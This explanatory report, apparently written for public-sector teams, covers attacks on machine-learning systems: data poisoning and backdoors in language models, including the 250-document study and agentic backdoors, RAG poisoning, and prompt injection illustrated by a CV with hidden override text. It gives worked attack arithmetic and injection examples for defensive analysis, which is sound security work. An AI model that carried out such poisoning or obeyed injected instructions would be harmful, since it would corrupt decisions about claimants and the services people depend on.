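Well before AI agents arrived, researchers noticed a gap between the attacks they studied and the ones that worried organisations. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, four of them in government. Attacks on models seemed futuristic to one analyst, who said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", meaning targeted scam emails and malicious software.

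The interviewers also asked which attack on machine learning would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model extraction and only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. The published answers add up to 29, so one of the counts is probably wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, so the answers are better evidence of what they feared than of what attackers did.

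*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and concerns. It also cites an earlier study of 15 practitioners that found evidence of real but rudimentary attacks. A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared the six most studied attacks with the way organisations used AI. Each attack was possible in at least some organisations, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real organisations rarely expose. Practitioners' low concern may have been reasonable, since few outsiders could access their models.

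The best-known criticism of laboratory attacks concerns their use of gradients. A gradient shows how much a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For the toy fraud model it is (0.5, 0.1), the same as the two parameters, so a fraudster who knew it could work out that using a fresh bank account lowers the score as much as dropping five claims from the address. Many laboratory attacks calculate gradients for far larger models. A real fraudster would probably guess that sharing a bank account looks suspicious, without calculating a gradient.

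In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attackers who compute gradients. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They then obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

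This evidence is better than a count of incidents because the researchers examined the attacks themselves. But it would miss the most successful attacks, because a page that the detector confidently judged harmless would never have joined the uncertain pile. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "we cannot prove it (yet)".

Apruzzese and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise how researchers measure the resources an attack takes. Papers usually count queries, the inputs an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on expertise, and a query count leaves out the hours of human work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 from leading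 security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars.

Reported success rates can also mislead. Some papers reported that attackers with no inside knowledge fooled image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference partly to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

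### Does a short record mean a small threat?

The number of recorded attacks on machine learning depends heavily on where one looks, so the low counts some people cite are weak evidence that the threat is small.

| Collection | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack scenarios, including exercises by researchers | 26, from 2016 to 2024 |
| AI Incident Database, searched for words such as "attack" | Matching cases | 254, from 2018 to 2024 |
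| AI Incident Database, complete | Harms and near-harms of every kind | 1,366, by March 2026 |
| Collection used to check the OWASP list | Mostly flaws in software | 7,714, by August 2026 |

The first two figures are from *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), and the third is from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The last is from *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Of the entries it could classify, 95% came from vulnerability databases, though it calls all its entries incidents. These databases can list vulnerabilities that no one has ever exploited, so the collection is weak evidence of how often attacks occur.

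Even a careful count of recorded attacks would support the argument only if people notice attacks, report them, and run much the same systems as before. If victims notice one attack in ten and report one in ten of those, 26 records would correspond to 2,600 attacks. Nobody knows the true fractions, but there are reasons to think they are low.

The first difficulty is noticing an attack. Security engineers at the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues visited mostly could not detect attacks on their models. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days afterwards, and staff did not see the email until the following afternoon. OpenAI had found the breach only by reviewing billions of past runs. The US Department of Education heard from Transluce 100 days after the attempt on its website. Pranks are easier to notice because the prankster usually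 wants an audience, so they are probably over-represented in the public record compared with quiet fraud.

Reporting is patchy too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit cases to the AI Incident Database. The database's 1,366 incidents have about four reports each, which suggests that it favours cases that make the news. A benefits office that discovers a way to fool its fraud model has good reason to fix the problem quietly, since publicity would teach the method to others.

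The OECD, an international economic organisation, counts an event as an AI incident only if it involves actual harm, which excludes failed attacks. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that near misses are worth recording. They also point out that EU law requires operators to keep certain logs for only six months, which may be too short to reveal an attack that develops slowly. Since August 2026 the EU has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but it has postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later.

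The argument is weakest where it relies on past systems resembling present ones. The phishing pages date from July 2022, before LLMs were common in public services. An attacker can try to mislead an LLM with ordinary sentences and no knowledge of gradients, and anyone can send a letter to a benefits office. Pustozerova and colleagues still say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing and stolen passwords to sophisticated attacks on models. That is plausible, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, and their paper describes a growing number of incidents involving agents.

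The record can also lag behind events by months. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but no corresponding rise in their use by attackers. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may not describe quite the same thing, but some of the rise had apparently happened before officials could see it. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, so the announcement is not evidence of a rise in attacks on models.

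The lack of known gradient attacks is fair evidence that they are unlikely against a risk-scoring model that outsiders cannot query freely, because lying on the form is easier. It is poor evidence that a letter-reading assistant or a casework agent built on an LLM is safe, because an attack there may need only a few sentences. Teams score likelihood and harm separately because a rare attack can still matter if the harm is large enough.

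A team can get better evidence from its own service. For example, DWP would learn more about its attackers by searching a month of scanned letters for text addressed to a machine than by consulting any public database.

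## Data poisoning: corrupting what a model learns from or looks up

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up, so that its later outputs serve the attacker. An attacker who slips false cases into the training data, or a false page into the reference documents, can cause bad decisions without ever interacting with the model. NIST's taxonomy uses "poisoning" mainly for attacks on training, while researchers who study retrieval-augmented generation also use it for false documents in the collection a model searches. A threat model needs to cover both kinds of attack.

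| Form | What the attacker wants | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | A model that works badly for everyone | Thousands of junk claims make the risk scores useless |
| Targeted poisoning | Wrong decisions about one case or one group | The model flags everybody in one postcode |
| Backdoor | Normal behaviour until a chosen trigger appears | Any letter with a certain odd phrase goes to the bottom of the pile |
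| Fine-tuning or feedback poisoning | Any of the above, through the data used to adapt a model | Users repeatedly mark wrong answers as helpful |
| Retrieval poisoning | A false answer taken from a false document | A chatbot repeats a wrong deadline from a planted page |

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, usually with far fewer examples than the original training used.

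A false fact planted in a collection of documents is different from a planted instruction. If a planted page gives the wrong closing date for a grant, a model that repeats the date is working as intended, but from bad data. If the page tells the model to ignore the other documents, that is indirect prompt injection, which a later section covers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the same distinction. It also explains that false facts are hard to filter because attackers write them to be fluent, relevant and plausible, so a filter that checks only the text relies on something the attacker controls. An official who knows the closing date would spot the error immediately.

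### The attacker's problem

Let *D* be the clean training data and *P* the records that the attacker adds. Training finds the parameters that minimise the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, on both together:

*θ*(*P*) = the *θ* that minimises *L*_train(*θ*; *D* ∪ *P*)

The attacker has a different loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is to choose *P*, with at most *k* records, to minimise

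*L*_attacker(*θ*(*P*))

This is called a bilevel problem because comparing two choices of *P* means working out what training would do with each. Real attackers often skip this calculation and add records with the wrong label.

Suppose a model computes one number for each claim and sets its cut-off halfway between the average for honest claims and the average for fraudulent ones. In the training data, 100 honest claims average 20 and 100 fraudulent ones average 80, so the cut-off is 50. An attacker adds 20 records with a value of 110, all labelled honest. The honest average becomes

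(100 × 20 + 20 × 110) / 120 = 35

and the cut-off moves to (35 + 80) / 2 = 57.5. A fraudulent claim that scores 55 used to go to an investigator and now goes through.

The attack partly works even with correct labels. If investigators marked the same 20 records as fraudulent, the fraudulent average would rise to 85 and the cut-off would move to 52.5, a third of the original shift. Adding clean data reduces the shift much more than correcting the labels does. With 10,000 honest claims instead of 100, the 20 mislabelled records would move the cut-off only to 50.1.

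The proportion of training text that is poisoned also matters when an attacker wants to make a language model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in this proportion. If backdoors followed the same rule, the huge training sets of modern models would be a good defence against them.

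### Tay and other early cases

The best-known case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), users tweeted abuse at it to get the abuse into its training data. Tay began posting abuse itself, and Microsoft took it down after less than a day.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two more cases. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. All three systems gave attackers that control because they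 kept learning from whatever strangers sent.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could tamper with training data that looks more secure. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains on one has to download the images themselves. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few domains, served nothing harmful, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

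Their other attack used Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

### The 250-document study

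In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest poisoning experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

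The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, and then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect it.

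In the toy model, by contrast, more clean data almost cancelled the attack. A plausible reason for the difference is that every honest claim pulls the average back, whereas ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so teaches the model nothing about how to respond to it. Further clean training did slowly weaken the backdoor in a separate test, where the trigger switched the output from English to German.

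The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concluded that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed". Anthropic described the behaviour in the study as low-stakes and left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Do 250 documents threaten a public service?

Poisoning is a leading threat to public services only if attackers can get poisoned documents into the training data, the backdoor survives later training, the trigger reaches the service and the result does harm. The finding that 250 documents are enough does not show that these conditions are met.

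Getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take far more than 250 attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. In a large public crawl of the web, 3.4% of pages had comments. When the researchers simulated planting text there, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents.

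Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that. They did not post on real websites, some of which would have blocked a bot, and they tested one openly published set of filters, which a company such as Anthropic may not use. Anthropic also considers access the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. Getting the documents in is probably feasible for a state but not for a disgruntled claimant.

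It is less certain that poisoning survives later training. Developers first train a model on web text, then on selected examples that turn it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives a realistic version of that second stage. Graf and colleagues tried a milder poison, comments that favoured one company over a rival. In their two largest models (709 million and 1.3 billion parameters), less than 15% of the effect remained after the second stage. They also found that having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

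In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which would download and run the attacker's program. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

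That figure is for a trigger that occurs naturally, a file path containing the name of the AI company. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant, the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, which is still ten times the well-known 250. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

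Larger models kept less of the poison in the follow-up experiments by Graf and colleagues, but more of it in those by Hu and colleagues. The second stage of training may be able to overwrite a general preference but not a rule about a trigger that never appears in that stage's data. Both teams used models far smaller than the ones behind public services, so neither result establishes how much of the poison those larger models would keep.

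There is one reported case from outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and could then bypass the model's restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person got text into a commercial model's training data, and its effect survived in the released model. The result was a jailbreak, though, which users can often achieve without poisoning any data.

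The trigger and the harm depend on the service. On GOV.UK Chat, a user who typed a secret trigger would fill only their own screen with gibberish. If the trigger were a common phrase, such as the name of a benefit, the chatbot would fail for everyone who asked about that benefit. Someone could put a trigger in a letter that the letter-reading assistant will process, but staff who found a garbled summary would read the original. A backdoor that sorted letters into the wrong pile without staff noticing would do more harm, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant one.

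Agents give the most reason for concern. Hu and colleagues' natural trigger worked on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so an attacker might not have to deliver anything to the service. But their attack needs an agent that can run any command. A casework agent restricted to a short list of actions, such as looking up an address or issuing a certificate, could not download the attacker's program even if the backdoor worked.

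The 250-document result is therefore a weak argument for treating poisoning as a leading threat to a chatbot built on a bought-in model. The question is open for agents with unrestricted use of a computer.

### Models that learn from citizens

A department that retrains a model on citizens' submissions makes an attacker's work much easier, because claimants write the training data. They can put a trigger on their next form to try to get money.

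The attacker's main obstacle is getting false records labelled as honest. In the toy case, a record with a value of 110 is so far above the cut-off that an investigator would check it and probably not label it honest. But suppose the department investigates only the claims above the cut-off and treats all the others as honest when it retrains. An attacker could then submit 20 false claims that score 49. They would all pass and enter the training data as honest, raising the cut-off to 52.4. Another 20 false claims at 52 would raise it to 54.4 at the next retraining. The attacker would then have achieved more than half of the original shift without changing any labels, and the department would have paid out on 40 false claims.

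Checking a random sample of the claims that passed would expose this and give the department an unbiased estimate of how much fraud it misses.

Attackers may also want to hurt other people. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and describe attacks on a subpopulation, such as everyone who shares a few characteristics. These attacks need little knowledge of the model, and the number of records they need is proportional to the size of the group. A small group would therefore take the fewest records to attack, and a rise in errors that affected only a few hundred people would barely change the overall accuracy.

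Language models are also vulnerable when they are fine-tuned, as a department might do using a year of its letters and the labels staff gave them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the fine-tuning data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour from less exposure to poisoned data.

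Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples meant to make a model answer in German. A model trained only on those examples did so at most 2% of the time, but models trained on 50,000 of them among a million clean examples did so 84% of the time on average. This may be partly because training was close to unstable when most of the data was poisoned. The effect also depended on the clean examples having a similar format to the poisoned ones, and it disappeared when the clean examples were replaced with general instructions. The set-up is unusual, but it shows that a team should not rely on clean data to dilute the effect of poisoned data.

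User feedback becomes training data when a department uses it to adjust a model. Clicks on a "was this answer helpful?" button can't corrupt the model while staff only read the results. Once the department trains on those clicks, anyone who can use the button can influence what the model learns.

### False documents in a retrieval corpus

To poison a retrieval corpus, the attacker does not need to influence training at all. The false document has to pass two stages: the search must return it for the target question, and the model must believe it. The chance of success is therefore

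P(search returns it) × P(model adopts it, given that the search returned it)

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) described an attack that added five false texts for each target question to a collection of nearly 2.7 million. The system then gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) pointed out that such attacks work only if the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those the search returns. It proposed an attack that needs only one document, which says the correct answer is out of date. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), that attack succeeded at least 95% of the time in the original experiments.

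Most of these experiments used simpler search than real services use. GOV.UK Chat, for example, cuts pages into chunks and then reorders the results by how relevant and up to date they are. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that many attacks weaken substantially under such conditions, because attackers tune a whole document but the system evaluates it in chunks. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also found that reordering sharply reduces the success of existing attacks, but argues that stronger attacks can overcome this defence.

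*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports an attack that got its documents returned in 38% of 50 attempts when the system searched only by meaning, and in none when the system also searched by keyword. Attackers who prepared for both kinds of search succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts. Keyword search is therefore worth adding because it is inexpensive and stops some attacks, but it is not a reliable defence.

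Resistance to poisoning also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters* cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which systems built on Claude resisted markedly better than others. That is good news for GOV.UK Chat, though its preference for current pages might make it more likely to use a false page that someone had just published. Its best protection is still that outsiders cannot publish on GOV.UK.

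*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that poison in a corpus can persist across queries and sessions, so one poisoned page may mislead every citizen who asks the relevant question. But a poisoned corpus is much easier to repair than a poisoned model. Staff can delete the page and update the index in minutes, whereas removing something a model has learned may mean training it again.

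The casework agent has a more awkward problem, because it retrieves text from a citizen's file and the citizen writes part of that file. Suppose a claimant's letter mentions "the extension your office agreed on 3 March" when nobody agreed to one. A human caseworker would see that only the claimant says so, but an agent that retrieves the sentence without its source could treat the extension as a fact. Claimants could always lie in letters, but their lies are more effective when the system doesn't keep track of who wrote what.

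### Model files from suppliers

An attacker can also tamper with the finished model. Many public bodies download models that somebody else trained, as DWP did for its letter-scanning tools, which use one from Facebook's AI group. A downloaded file can be dangerous in two different ways.

A saved model file may contain ordinary malicious software. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (2023), Martin R of the NCSC warned that loading a file in Pickle, a widely used format for saving models, can run any code hidden in it. The attacker then controls the computer, whatever the model does. Safer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem. Scanning tools help with Pickle files but may miss the most sophisticated attacks.

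Alternatively, the file may be harmless to load but contain backdoored parameters. A safer file format does not prevent this, since the parameters are only numbers. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove the backdoor either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks in which the backdoor persists through the buyer's own fine-tuning, and one in which it emerges only after fine-tuning, so tests on delivery would not find it.

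Buyers can check part of this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one the supplier published, nobody has altered the file since the supplier computed the hash. A match does not show that the supplier was honest or that its training data was clean, so buyers still have to decide whom to trust. A model from an unknown account on a public repository is a poor choice for a benefits system, however well it scores on tests.

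### Defences

Testing catches general degradation fairly well, because a badly damaged model makes visibly more mistakes. It is weak against backdoors, since a team that does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

A public body can protect data it controls more effectively by limiting who can change it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises restricting the accounts that can reach training data and protecting them with strong authentication. The same applies to a retrieval corpus, where a second person could approve changes to pages that affect payments or deadlines. These controls do not stop a claimant from writing a false letter, so a department also needs to know who supplied each citizen submission.

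A provenance record lists where each training example or document came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. In the toy case, if all 20 poisoned records came from one address and the department counted each address once, the cut-off would move only to 50.4. For the casework agent, the record lets the system pass each sentence to the model with its author, so that the claim about 3 March stays labelled as the claimant's.

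Provenance records also make backups useful. The Australian guidance recommends keeping copies of training data so that an organisation can restore a clean version and retrain. The organisation needs a record of dates and sources to tell which copy is clean.

Statistical checks can also help. One old method trains the model with and without each new example and rejects examples that make it less accurate. A simpler method compares each retrained model with the previous one before using it. A cut-off that jumps from 50 to 57.5 should prompt questions, but an attacker who moves it two points at a time might go unnoticed unless the team also compares the model with one from a year earlier.

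A public body can do little about the training data of a model it buys in. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six image collections to add hashes so that people who download the images can detect whether any have been replaced, but that kind of fix is for developers to make. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. They suggest giving the agent only the access it needs and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These limits work the same way whether the bad command came from a poisoned web page, a tampered file or an honest mistake.

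## Prompt injection: what it is and whether it can be removed

Prompt injection means getting a model to treat untrusted text as instructions. The injected text changes the model's task, unlike a false fact planted in a document. The attacker needs no access to the training data and may need only a sentence of ordinary English.

### How an application builds a prompt

In December 2025 David C of the NCSC, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, used the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs with an LLM. One candidate's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works like this:

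1. The developer writes a fixed instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements.
2. The candidate uploads the CV. The application extracts its text, including any words in white type on a white background, because extraction ignores colour.
3. The application joins its own instruction and the CV's text into one prompt.
4. The model processes the whole prompt and writes a response. The hidden sentence may influence it as much as the developer's instruction does.
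5. The application treats the response as an honest score, and the candidate gets an interview.

The candidate submitted the CV through the proper form, without breaking into anything, and the output was in the expected format. David C attributes the mistake to the developer, who joins trusted and untrusted text and then relies on the response as if a firm boundary had kept them apart.

An LLM-based assistant that reads citizens' letters instead of CVs works the same way, but it produces a summary or an urgency label instead of a score.

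### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

An injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the model, and indirect when the text sits in a document or web page that the model is processing for someone else. The CV is an indirect injection, and its victim is the recruiter using the tool.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get forbidden output from a model. The term describes a goal, whereas injection is a method, so one attack can be both. For example, a user who tells GOV.UK Chat to drop its instructions and write abuse is attempting both. If the user instead asks for the same abuse as part of a bedtime story, without contradicting any instruction, that is only a jailbreak. The CV is only an injection, because the recruiter allows the output "invite to interview".

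The distinction matters when a team chooses its defences. A filter for forbidden content is unlikely to stop "invite to interview", because the phrase contains nothing forbidden. A jailbreak check on the user's question, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, does not examine text that arrives in a document.

### A letter that asks for urgent treatment

Suppose a tenant writes to a council about rent arrears and ends the letter, "Please treat this as urgent." The request is in plain view and meant for whoever opens the letter. If an LLM reads the letter and labels it urgent, it is not obvious whether this counts as prompt injection.

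The label alone does not show that the model made a mistake, because letters are supposed to influence how a council sorts its post. If the tenant had written that bailiffs were coming on Friday, and the council's instructions counted an eviction date as urgent, the same label would be correct. A tenant may ask for priority, but the council decides who gets it, so the model is wrong to follow the letter's request instead of the council's rule.

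To test whether a model is following a request in its input as an instruction, a team can replace the request with a sentence that only reports it, such as "The writer asks for urgent treatment." If the model's label changes, it was probably following the original request.

If a model follows an instruction in a tenant's letter, it has treated untrusted text as a command, so the service is vulnerable to prompt injection. A tenant who meant no harm has not attacked the service, because an attack requires ill intent. A council that logged the letter as an attempted attack would be blaming the tenant for a fault in its own software.

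The tools that DWP uses to scan post raise a different problem. They estimate whether a letter implies a given statement, so a letter might score highly on "this letter is urgent" because its writer says it is urgent, without the model following any instruction. Rewording the request would not help, because the label would still depend on what the writer claims.

A definition of prompt injection that included every influence of outside text would be too broad. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has to change its behaviour when it reads a tool's documentation. Whether such a change counts as an injection depends on whether the writer had the authority to make it, which the text alone may not reveal.

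### How databases solved a similar problem

Many programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A badly written program builds each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. To look up a claimant, it might put the surname between two apostrophes:

find the claim where surname = 'Smith'

A claimant called O'Brien can break this program by accident. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately puts a real command after the apostrophe, and can use it to steal or alter the whole database.

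A parameterised query prevents this by handling the command and the surname separately:

find the claim where surname = ?

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap with the surname, which it can compare with other surnames but cannot run. A search for O'Brien finds the claim, and the attacker's command is treated as a surname that matches nobody. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution did not depend on getting better at recognising malicious text.

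An LLM has no equivalent step that fixes the command before the data arrives. At each point it computes

P(next token | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are all the tokens so far, the developer's and the candidate's together. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which token. A label such as "the CV starts here" only adds more tokens to the list. This is why David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous: it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar cure.

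SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add generative AI to most applications.

### The argument that no complete fix exists

The NCSC's case can be set out in four steps:

1. The model receives instructions and untrusted text as one stream of tokens.
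2. Any separation it makes between them comes from training, so it is a statistical tendency and not an enforced rule.
3. Attackers can keep rewording an instruction, and no training set or list of banned phrases covers every version.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the model will ignore an injected instruction, so the design of the system has to limit the damage.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that represents all text in the same way. The proof combines three results: the origin of a piece of text cannot be reliably recovered from its representation, untrusted text enters the computations that control what the model does, and a finite amount of training cannot ensure the same response to every possible wording of the same meaning.

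The proof does not cover models with an enforced separation between instructions and data. It also rules out only perfect protection, which few security measures provide. A model that obeyed one injected instruction in ten billion would be consistent with the proof and good enough for almost any public service. How much a department should worry about the proof therefore depends on how often attacks succeed and whether engineers can build models with that separation.

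### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

A learned separation might still work well. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that LLMs often give text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. They generated examples in which instructions from different sources conflicted, and trained models to ignore the lower-ranked ones. This made the models much more resistant to attacks, including types not in the training examples, with little loss of ability. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the ranking from three levels to five.

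A ranking helps when instructions conflict. If the council never told its assistant how to decide what is urgent, the tenant's request doesn't conflict with any instruction, and the model could follow it without breaking the ranking. Clear instructions from the operator are therefore part of the defence.

Developers can also mark untrusted text, most simply by putting labelled tags around a letter. The StruQ scheme uses special tokens, and if the application strips those tokens from everything outsiders send, an attacker cannot forge the marks. David C accepts that marking makes injection harder. But it works only if the model treats the marked text as data rather than instructions. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) says this is not guaranteed without training on the scheme. Even a trained model has only learned not to follow instructions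 in a letter and could still follow them, unlike a database, which cannot run a surname as a command.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. A department should therefore ask whether a supplier tested its product against attackers who knew how it worked. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

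### Separate channels inside the model

Engineers built today's LLMs to receive everything as one stream, but future models could be different. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes giving the model a signal that marks each token's privilege level. Earlier methods supplied this signal only at the input, so its effect might weaken as the text passed through the model's layers. The new method also feeds it into the inner layers.

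*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other possibilities, including blocks of data that cannot act as instructions. It presents these as research directions, so a department cannot assume that the model it buys today has them.

A privilege signal marks where each token came from, which the formula above leaves out. But training still determines how the model uses the signal, so the separation remains statistical. A stricter design could prevent a letter from affecting what the assistant does at all, but then the assistant could not sort letters.

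Completely separating instructions from data would still leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by influencing the values it passes to a tool. If a letter gives a false bank account number, an agent that copies the number into a payment form sends the money to the wrong person, even though the letter contains no instructions.

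### What the 2026 tests measured

The strongest reply to the NCSC's pessimism is that attacks now fail much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks got past that model, from late 2025, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how the developer tested the model, gave a rate of 0.7% within ten attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The two sets of attacks differ, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

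The newer benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or controls a computer through its screen. People wrote the attacks for public competitions, and Gray Swan kept about 1,800 that worked well across several models. An attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from almost the same set of attacks and from OpenAI's own tests.

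| Model and test | Source of the attacks | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's tests | Automated attacker | 0.21% indirect, 0.01% direct | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
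| Claude Fable 5.1, screen control | Automated attacker tuned to the scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
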